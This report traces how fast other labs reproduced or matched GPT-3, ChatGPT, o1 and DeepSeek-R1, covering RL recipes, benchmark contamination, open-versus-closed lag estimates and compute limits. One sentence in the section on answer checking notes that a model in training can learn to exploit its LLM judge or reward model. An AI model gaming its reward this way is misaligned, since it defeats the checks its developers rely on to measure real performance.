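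In *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared three levels of problem difficulty on the same small distilled model. Training worked best on problems the model sometimes solved, while the hardest set, on which its average reward began at 0.17, hindered its learning. Xiaomi's team found that dropping easy problems made training unstable, so it drew 10% of its questions from problems the model had already mastered.

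**Checking answers.** The DAPO team had a language model rewrite each question so that its answer was a whole number, which kept the reward program from parsing answers incorrectly. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c was changed to ask for a + b + c. Hu and colleagues excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions. They also found that DeepSeek's separate reward for correct formatting was unnecessary, because a base model with a clear prompt learned the format from the accuracy reward alone.

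When Tang and colleagues moved to harder problems, they replaced fixed rules with another language model that compared each answer with the reference. This method accepts more correct answers, but the model in training can learn to exploit the judging model, as DeepSeek had found with reward models.

The groups disagree about GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork teams removed it, and the last two found that it held their models back. When Tang and colleagues removed it from their 104-billion-parameter run, the reward crashed, probably because they were pushing rare tokens much harder. They also compared four algorithms on that model. Among three of them, the faster learners were less stable, and GRPO was the slowest and most stable. The fourth was stable but gave the model little incentive to write longer responses.

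The early papers hardly mention a problem that can ruin a training run. Developers use one program to write responses quickly and another to train the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights. Training divides one probability by another, so small errors can grow. In Tang and colleagues' tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, the usual way of calculating this ratio made training collapse within about 800 steps. They fixed it by taking the new probability from the training program and the old one from the program that had written the response. They also used higher-precision numbers for the few calculations that involve exponentials. Like Meta's engineers with OPT-175B, they had to solve a numerical problem that wasn't covered in any recipe.

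### Reasoning models from rival labs

Other AI companies were building reasoning models while academics reran R1's training, and several had a head start.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | −53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | −32 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 28 |
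| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 35 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 5 March 2025 | 44 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | 99 |

The Google and Alibaba models came out before R1, so they cannot be reproductions of it and are better understood as responses to o1. Alibaba's preview scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME and 33.5% on the 2025 test. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored about the same four months later (48.1% and 36.0%).

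Kimi k1.5 is the clearest case of parallel discovery. Moonshot published it on the same day as R1, with a detailed report and an AIME score of 77.5%. Zeng, Huang and colleagues noted that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both used simple reinforcement learning on final answers, with no model to grade the steps and no search through partial solutions. SimpleRL-Reason used a similar method, developed independently, so at least three groups had it by January 2025. Evidently, anyone who had seen o1 and had a good enough base model could arrive at the idea.

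xAI and Anthropic disclosed too little about their training for outsiders to say what they took from DeepSeek. A month is very little time to train, test and release a flagship model, so most of the work on Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably predates R1. Alibaba's March version of QwQ continued a project that was already under way. Of the models in the table, Qwen3 is the only one whose developers had three months to use R1's paper. Its largest version scored 85.7% on the 2024 AIME and 81.5% on the 2025 test.

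### How much the reinforcement learning did

A rerun can match DeepSeek's score without reproducing its effect, in which a model taught itself to reason. Several papers from 2025 gave reasons to doubt that reruns had reproduced this effect.

Noise explains some of the smaller gains. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under the same conditions. Changing only the random seed could move a score on the 2024 AIME by 5 to 15 points, and changing the machines could move it by up to 8. Many gains from reinforcement learning on small models shrank under controlled testing, often until they were no longer statistically significant. A rise from near zero to 50%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, is far too big to be noise of this kind. However, noise could account for much of the difference between competing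 algorithms whose scores are two or three points apart.

The starting models are a more serious problem, because nearly all the early reruns used Qwen2.5. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that its base versions already reflect on their own answers before any reinforcement learning, so words like "wait" appearing during training are weak evidence that the training taught the model to reflect. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by many of the people behind SimpleRL-Reason, reached the same conclusion and repeated the training on ten base models, including ones from Meta and Mistral.

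Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Spurious Rewards* that the reward sometimes matters little. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them meaningless, and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
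| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from real ones, apparently because they strengthened the model's useful habit of working through problems by writing code that it never runs. It did so in 65% of responses before training and in over 90% afterward, whatever the reward. Random rewards can strengthen such a habit because GRPO's clipping favors patterns that are already common. The same rewards mostly failed to improve Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2.

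In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for the gains on MATH-500. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. From this partial text, it reproduced the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on problems newer than the model. Qwen had evidently seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining, so almost any training that made it write more confidently could bring those answers out.

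The same paper contains the best reply to *Spurious Rewards*. Its researchers repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. So models do learn something from correct rewards, but the tests that most 2025 papers used exaggerated how much.

Newer contests are a cleaner test because models are less likely to have memorized the problems, and scores on them are lower. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME and 36.0% on the 2025 test, while Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% and 46.3%. Both 2025 scores are still far above what a base model usually gets, so memorization can explain only part of the gain from reinforcement learning.

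Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised a fundamental objection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let each model try a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved many more problems than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its reinforcement-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

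For example, suppose training raises the chance of solving problem A from 5% to 60% and lowers the chance of solving problem B from 2% to 0.1%.

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | A, 100 attempts | B, 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 99% | 87% |
| Trained model | 60% | 0.1% | 100% | 10% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it has become reliable at what the base model could already do occasionally, and it has lost some of the variety that let the base model find B by chance.

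A weakness of this test is that it counts lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit it at least once in 128 attempts about 12% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that most of these problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

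Nvidia researchers disputed the conclusion within weeks. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that the runs Yue and colleagues had examined were too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and report that it solved problems its starting model could not solve even with many attempts. The gains were largest on kinds of logic puzzle the starting model had hardly seen. That fits both papers, because a base model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics has more hidden mathematical ability for further training to bring out and less to learn.

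Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter run is the largest study to address the question. They describe a short "discovery" phase, in which training made new kinds of solution available to the model, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which the model became more reliable at them. The run also avoids two problems of the 2025 studies, since it did not use a Qwen base model and its score hardly fell on newer tests. After the first stage, it scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, 83.3% on the 2025 test and 84.2% on the 2026 test. But it is only one run from one lab, and the comparisons of algorithms and settings all come from the 104-billion-parameter model, because the team could not afford to repeat them at full size.

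## Whether the delays have shortened

The first downloadable model better than GPT-3 became available 33 months after GPT-3's release. The equivalent delay was about 12 months for ChatGPT and just over four months for OpenAI's o1. By this measure, rivals became almost eight times as fast in under five years. The trend is much less clear under stricter standards for what counts as a match.

### The three cases side by side

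Each delay in the table starts on the day the public first saw the new ability. In the third case that was the release of o1-preview, because R1 was DeepSeek's answer to o1. Other groups then tried to reproduce R1's recipe.

| Standard | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First demonstration | 28 May 2020 | 30 November 2022 | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) |
| Detailed written recipe | In the same paper | March 2022 (InstructGPT) | 20 January 2025 (R1) |
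| First capability match by another lab | Jurassic-1-Jumbo, August 2021: 14 to 15 months | Claude 2, July 2023: 7 months at most | R1: 4 months |
| First match that anyone could download | LLaMA, March 2023: 33 months | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023: 12 months | R1: 4 months |
| First explicit replication | OPT-175B, May 2022: 23 months, disputed | None | None of the whole recipe |
| First fully open rerun | None | None | None |

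DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper but kept it private for another year, so the table uses the first similar model that its developer announced. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, Anthropic's Claude 2 has 119.9 and a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo has 119.6. The first Claude, released in March 2023, may already have been as good, so seven months is an upper limit for the delay after ChatGPT. Mixtral's date is based on visitors' votes. On Epoch AI's index, a later Mistral model, Mixtral 8x22B, passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024, almost 17 months after ChatGPT.

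Five of the six cells in the last two rows are empty, and Cottier came to doubt the only entry. Llama 2-Chat is the closest to a replication of ChatGPT, but Meta changed the method. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's RLHF method closely, but only for summarizing Reddit posts. No outside group has published a run that puts DeepSeek's base model through every stage of R1's training. The DAPO team matched one of DeepSeek's side experiments, on a 32-billion-parameter model, 56 days after R1's release. Mistral, using its own base model, came within about 4 points of R1-Zero on the AIME 141 days after the release.

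The open projects came close to a fully open reproduction, but none achieved one. GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM were weaker than GPT-3, Tülu 3 used a different training method from OpenAI's and a base model from Meta, and Olmo 3 was trained partly on other models' reasoning traces.

An empty cell can also mean that nobody wanted to attempt the reproduction. By 2022, DeepMind's formula implied that a much smaller model trained on more text would match GPT-3 with a third of the computing, so a faithful rerun would have wasted money. Groups lose interest in a recipe once a better one appears, so lags measured by the strictest definition of reproduction may never end.

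### Too few cases, too many differences

The order of the three delays, from longest to shortest, is weak evidence that rivals have become faster, because delays unrelated to their dates would fall in that order one time in six. The cases also differ in three ways that would shorten the later delays even if rivals had not become faster.

The new training step became much cheaper after GPT-3. By Cottier's estimate, GPT-3's final training run cost about 40 times what DeepSeek lists for turning its base model into R1. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used a small fraction of GPT-3's computing. A group can repeat a cheap step several times in the time one expensive run takes, without needing approval for a large budget.

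The developers also published different amounts of material, giving rivals a detailed method but no weights for GPT-3, almost nothing for o1, and both a method and weights for R1.

The third difference is the supply of free base models. In 2020, a group that wanted to reproduce GPT-3 had to pretrain its own model. The groups that copied ChatGPT could start from LLaMA, and those that repeated R1's reinforcement learning could start from Qwen2.5, so both skipped pretraining, the most expensive stage.

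Separating a general speed-up from these differences would require an unusual case, such as a recent recipe that was both expensive and secret. o1 comes closest, since OpenAI published no recipe and DeepSeek still matched it in 130 days. But DeepSeek had already developed GRPO and was well advanced with V3, the base model for R1, so the 130 days cover mainly the last and cheapest part of the work.

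### The claim that catch-up time halves

More cases can be compared by measuring how long rivals took to match a model's benchmark scores instead of reproducing its recipe. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divide the years since 2022 into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. Each era has its own set of benchmarks. They report that open-weight models catch up with the first leading closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry, and a simple, striking rule is good for business, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

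The table shows lags recalculated from release dates. The last column shows each lag divided by the average time between releases of leading closed models in that era, which Cloutier and colleagues put at 213, 120 and 51 days.

| Era | Closed model | First open-weight match | Lag in days | Compared with previous era | Lag in closed releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5, 30 November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 601 | – | 2.8 |
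| Reasoning | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 258 | 43% | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 147 | 57% | 2.9 |
| Agentic, second pair | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 187 | 72% | 3.7 |

With the first agentic pair, the lags are about 20, 8.5 and 4.8 months, which fits the halving fairly well. The first lag is counted from ChatGPT's launch. Counting instead from 1 March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API, shortens it to 510 days, almost exactly twice the next era's 258.

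The second agentic pair gives a delay of six months, a smaller improvement. It is arguably the better pair, because GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Cloutier and colleagues treat Opus 4.5 as the start of the era because most experts found it more reliable in use. That is a reasonable opinion about products, but it also sets a lower standard for the open models to match.

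The lags in the earlier eras depend just as much on which pair of models is compared. Cloutier and colleagues say that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o within the first era, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Those two models came out 227 days apart, so with that pair the lags are 7.5 months, 8.5 months, and then 4.8 or 6 months, which means the lag grows before it shrinks. If R1 counts as the match for o1-preview, as it does on the index that Raschka uses, the second lag drops to 130 days and the third is longer than the second. Because each era has only one data point, a few changes like these could undo the trend.

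The last column raises a different doubt, because open-weight models still trail by two to four releases, and closed labs now release models about four times as often as they did in the first era. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". The gap in months is the better measure of when a particular skill will become freely available, while the number of releases is more useful for judging how much a leading lab can do that its followers can't.

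Cloutier and colleagues considered whether closed labs are making the lag look shorter by testing their models for longer before release. GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which is a guess, the related Claude Fable 5 was released 114 days later. A shorter wait at the leading lab makes the measured lag longer, so this comparison gives no reason to think that longer testing explains the shorter lag.

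### Averages and release-day lags

Epoch AI's averages don't show the lag halving. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months (3.5 in the detailed calculation, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months. The increase is too small to mean much, since four is well within the earlier interval. Epoch AI had also changed its method, from measuring the distance between the open and closed curves at each score to averaging the lag on each day. Still, if the lag had halved with each era, the average should have clearly fallen.

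Individual delays also varied widely around the averages. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. But in the summer of 2024 Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap did not reopen until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September.

Raschka lists the lag for several major models on the day their weights became public.

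| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 27 July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

These lags have not steadily shortened or lengthened. The shortest and longest came 27 days apart, at the end of 2026. Ergo is the best open-weight model from a US developer, but it scored 323 on the index, below Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo's 175-day lag therefore shows how far Amazon trails, while the lag of the best open-weight model was about three months in early December.

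Llama 3.1 405B has a lag of 71 days in this table and 601 in the one before because the two sources measured different things. SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to pass GPT-3.5, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first in its comparison to do so, though it passed by a wide margin. Raschka measured the time since the best closed model had been no better than Llama. Counting back 71 days from Llama's release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Epoch AI's pairing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which counts a statistical tie as a match, would cut the lag to 33 days.

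Methods like SemiAnalysis's measure how long a particular lead lasted, while Raschka's measures how old a new open model's abilities are. Both are valid, but mixing them in one series would make it look as if the delays had shortened dramatically when they hadn't.

### Public and private tests

The biggest disagreements come from the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own set, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

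The results on individual tests explain most of the difference. On three sets of competition math problems, V4 Pro scored 1 to 5 points above Opus 4.6. It scored 17 points lower on a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private, and 16 points lower on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language. CAISI combines the tests into a rating in which a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task. It rated V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999, and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, at 1,260.

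CAISI's results call for some caution because it belongs to a government that competes with China over AI. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model three to six months behind the leading closed models, a larger gap than its benchmark table suggests.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found the same split on a larger scale. For each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model matching it. Open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the eight benchmarks with private questions and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and have grown since.

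The difference between public and private tests is probably real, because developers can tune a model toward questions they have seen. The size of the gap on private tests is less certain. Testers often run open models on outside companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and faulty setups there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private math benchmark, which may have raised closed models' scores. Both problems would make the gap look larger than it is. Much of the data from 2023 and 2024 came from developers, so the gap's growth since then is less certain than its current size.

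*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds nearly the opposite trend. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. V3 and R1 came out only 25 days apart, so the widest gap by one measure almost coincides with the narrowest by another. The choice of tests probably explains this. The index consists of hard, recent benchmarks that reward long reasoning, and V3 was not a reasoning model. On the index, V3 scored level with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, but on SemiAnalysis's easier tests it scored level with GPT-4o. An index made of today's tests will therefore make the lag look especially large in the months just before open reasoning models arrived.

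The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills on the same private tasks over time. It gives them 70 short hacking tasks and has them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that two recent open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. This is the best evidence that a gap has narrowed since R1, though AISI has not published the 2025 results in detail.

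The table compares the tests for those two models, with the closed model that each one matched.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AISI, simulated networks | At least 7 months (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Just under 7 months (Claude Opus 4.5) |
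| CAISI, all subjects | About 8 months (GPT-5) | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |

The last figure in the right-hand column comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were close to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The gap between the two rows of AISI results may reflect task length. The main simulated network requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and a model can fail there because it lacks a skill or because it loses track of the task.

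The narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind. The longer gaps are not confined to hacking. Epoch's September test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly also showed a lag of about seven months.

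Observers who rely partly on their own use of the models give estimates between the extremes. In July 2026 the newsletter Interconnects suggested that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. For the same model, Mowshowitz guessed 6 months, with a minimum of 4, and Raschka estimated about 3.

All this evidence indicates that the lag shortened considerably between ChatGPT and R1. The evidence since January 2025 is mixed. The lag has shortened on AISI's hacking tasks and on the Artificial Analysis index, stayed roughly level on Epoch AI's index, and grown on the 17 benchmarks. A fair estimate for late 2026 is three to eight months, nearer three on public benchmarks and nearer eight on private ones.

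### Matching a score without the recipe

A lab can match a rival's score by spending more, by using the same budget more efficiently, or by training on the outputs of the rival's model, so none of these lags measures how long it takes to learn another lab's method.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that labs can match a rival's model with very different amounts of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 with about 15 times as much compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a speculative 2.6 × 10²⁴), while DeepSeek V3 beat the original GPT-4 with about a sixth as much (3.4 × 10²⁴ against 2.1 × 10²⁵). Meta and DeepSeek both matched the capability of an OpenAI model, but neither had rebuilt the model itself.

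Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", and that Moonshot is closer to the leaders in post-training than in pretraining. If that is right, a single lag for K3 averages two different lags. Distillation widens the difference between them because stronger models' outputs can help a lab much more with post-training than with pretraining, which still takes computing and know-how.

The recipe lag can also be shorter than the capability lag. A lab may understand a published method within weeks, then need months to gather data, find enough chips and finish a large run. Small versions of R1's reinforcement learning were running within days of its release, but the resulting models scored far below R1. Ideas could therefore be spreading faster than before even if the gap in scores has held steady.

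### Methods that one lab took from another in 2026

When labs publish their methods, it is possible to time directly how ideas spread, at least for individual techniques. The clearest recent case is DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A standard language model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek added a small component called an indexer, which picks out the earlier tokens that matter, and the model compares each token with only those. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which uses the method, on 29 September 2025.

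Z.ai released GLM-5 with the same kind of attention on 11 February 2026, 135 days later. *GLM-5* (2026), by a team from the company and Tsinghua University, credits DeepSeek for the method. The team started from a base model with dense attention and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, on about 2.8 billion tokens, then trained the model and indexer together on 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for this joint training, about 47 times as many.

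Despite the small budget, the new version matched or beat the old one on three of four long-text tests and lost about 3 points on the fourth. The two versions tied after the team fine-tuned them on the same data. The team had also tried several other ways to reduce computation on a smaller model, including one that limited some layers to nearby text. The crudest lost 30 points on a long-text test, so Z.ai had good reason to prefer DeepSeek's method.

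The reuse is explicit and well documented, and Z.ai needed far less training than the first lab. But it shows only that one component works in another model. Z.ai started from its own base model, and much of the reduction in training may come from knowing in advance that the method would work.

Moonshot took much longer to adopt the same idea, releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 401 days after V3.2-Exp. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the model uses a version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention in 24 of its 93 layers and Moonshot's own design in the other 69. Moonshot could have used the method earlier but evidently preferred other designs, including in Kimi K3, so the gap is weak evidence of how hard the method was to copy.

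DeepSeek also adopts ideas from outside researchers. *DeepSeek-V4* credits others for Muon, an algorithm that decides how to adjust a model's parameters at each training step. One of the two papers it cites is probably Moonshot's report that Muon works for large language models, which Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* covered in February 2025. DeepSeek's model followed about 14 months later. Z.ai had used Muon in GLM-4.5 by August 2025, roughly six months after Moonshot's report, and had to modify it for GLM-5 because it worked poorly with one type of attention. DeepSeek also credits others for on-policy distillation, which it used to merge several specialist models into one.

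These delays run from four and a half months to more than a year, and they depend on release schedules and preferences as much as on difficulty. They are all longer than the 56 days outsiders took to match DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment, though a flagship model is a much bigger commitment. The published record seems to help labs that start from nothing a great deal. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote in November 2025 that some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many got near the best open models in just six months.

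All these examples come from companies that release their models' weights and describe their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their models, so outsiders can't measure how quickly those labs adopt a rival's method, or how quickly rivals learn theirs.

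## What still slows reproduction

Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3, but Cottier estimated that the project took only 78 days. Much of a reproduction lag passes before anyone starts work, while people at other labs notice the result, see why it matters and get a project approved. The team then has to get chips, engineers and data, train the model, and write up the results.

### Where OPT's 23 months went

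Training on OPT-175B ended on 6 January 2022, so a 78-day project must have started around 20 October 2021. By then GPT-3 had been public for about 510 days. After training, almost 120 more days passed before Meta published its paper in May 2022. The project's share of the lag is therefore

78 / 700 ≈ 11%

If Meta had somehow trained the model in a day, the lag would still have been over 20 months.

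Meta's logbook begins with the project, so it doesn't explain the 510 days before the project started. Missing software may explain part of the delay, because Nvidia did not publish its method for training across thousands of chips until April 2021, but the project didn't start for another six months. Cottier noticed that excitement about GPT-3 surged only when people began posting what they had done with OpenAI's API, well after the paper came out. He also estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (90% interval: 5 to 17 months), so few labs can have been planning a project of that size.

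Two other groups had similar lags for different reasons. GPT-NeoX-20B was an explicit attempt to match GPT-3, but it never did.

| Model | GPT-3 paper to project start | Building and training | Trained model to publication | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | None, already under way | 7 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months | Under 1 month | 20 to 21 months |
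| OPT-175B (Meta) | 17 months | 2.6 months | 4 months | 23 months |

DeepMind trained its model quickly but was slow to publish. EleutherAI started early and published immediately, but its part-time volunteers spent more than a year writing software and finding chips. Meta had the chips and engineers but started late. A single lag figure does not show which of these delays occurred.

Most of what slows reproduction today comes after other groups notice a release, which takes them almost no time if the release is famous. The Berkeley group had its small version of R1's training running four days after R1's release, and Hugging Face announced Open-R1 after eight.

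### Unpublished recipes and data

Around the time of GPT-3, labs that kept a model private still tended to publish its settings. Cottier tried to estimate how much each kind of disclosure helped other labs reproduce a model.

| Information | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the settings of a GPT-3-like model | Saves 8% of the total computing cost of a copy | 1% to 20% |
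| GPT-3's training code, for EleutherAI | Would have saved two months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, for Meta | Would have saved two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to process it, for EleutherAI | Would have saved four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These are one researcher's guesses, with very wide intervals. They suggest that secrecy delayed an experienced team by weeks and an inexperienced one by months, a small part of a two-year lag.

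Secrecy probably slows reproduction more in reinforcement learning. The DAPO team, for instance, had to make several changes of its own to GRPO to match DeepSeek's score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now say too little about their best models for anyone to attempt even that kind of reproduction.

Companies that release their models' weights also keep their training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a review by the organization behind Firefox, examined sixteen notable open releases. None came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Of the nine models that Cottier studied closely in 2022, one (GPT-NeoX-20B) had a fully public training dataset. The two samples aren't comparable enough to show a decline, but disclosing data has not become normal.

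Complete recipes do exist for some models. In *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) listed fully open families from the Allen Institute, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others. The newest of the fully open models he considered key for research was Olmo 3, from November 2025. He described Nvidia's Nemotron models as an intermediate case because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all of it. Outsiders can therefore learn exactly how some good models were built, but not the best ones.

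### Computing for large runs

A group that wants to reproduce pretraining can't start from a free base model and has to pay for a very large run. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, so 2,000 of them running at 40% would need

3.4 × 10²⁴ / (2,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.25 million seconds

or 49 days, without allowing for tests or failed runs. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that comes to between $4.7 million and $7.1 million.

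Reinforcement learning has become a large expense of its own. Even with 320 H200 chips, Tang and colleagues had to choose their method using a model about a tenth the size of the final one and hope the results would carry over.

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed that chips are in short supply even for a leading Chinese company. Demand came close to the limit of Moonshot's machines within 48 hours, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). On 19 July 2026 the company stopped taking new subscribers and reserved its existing capacity for current customers. A company this short of capacity has few chips to spare for experiments.

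The shortage of chips also gives followers a reason to use them more efficiently. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters that a new training algorithm needs only 20 trillion tokens to reach a quality that used to take 40 trillion, which would halve the cost. Moonshot also says that K3's design scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. These are the company's claims about its own product, but they are consistent with how little computing DeepSeek V3 needed.

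Money could become the tighter limit. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will be the first to run into funding trouble, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that the effects will show in their models three to nine months later. Moonshot was not in funding trouble in July. Its annualized revenue had passed $300 million in mid-June, and an unnamed source told 李 that the company was preparing a Hong Kong listing at a possible valuation of more than $30 billion.

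### Tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs tasks as well as chips. Contest problems are easy to find and check, but training an agent to do long jobs with software takes much more preparation. Each task needs a working copy of the software, a realistic request, and a test of whether the agent left everything in the right state. Every attempt needs a fresh copy, since the previous attempt may have changed files or broken something. With 16 attempts per task, as in R1-Zero's training, one pass through 10,000 tasks takes 160,000 sessions, some of which may last hours.

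If shortages of such tasks hold followers back, open-weight models should be closest to the leaders where tasks are easiest to collect and check. In February 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, picked out coding as the one field where he expected them to stay close, because public code is plentiful and programs can test it. Mozilla's comparison from late summer fits that. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 was well ahead on GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional office work and relies on expert grading. Its lead over K3 was 92 rating points, so it should win a share of

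1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 63%

of head-to-head comparisons. Mozilla notes that developers ran most of these tests themselves.

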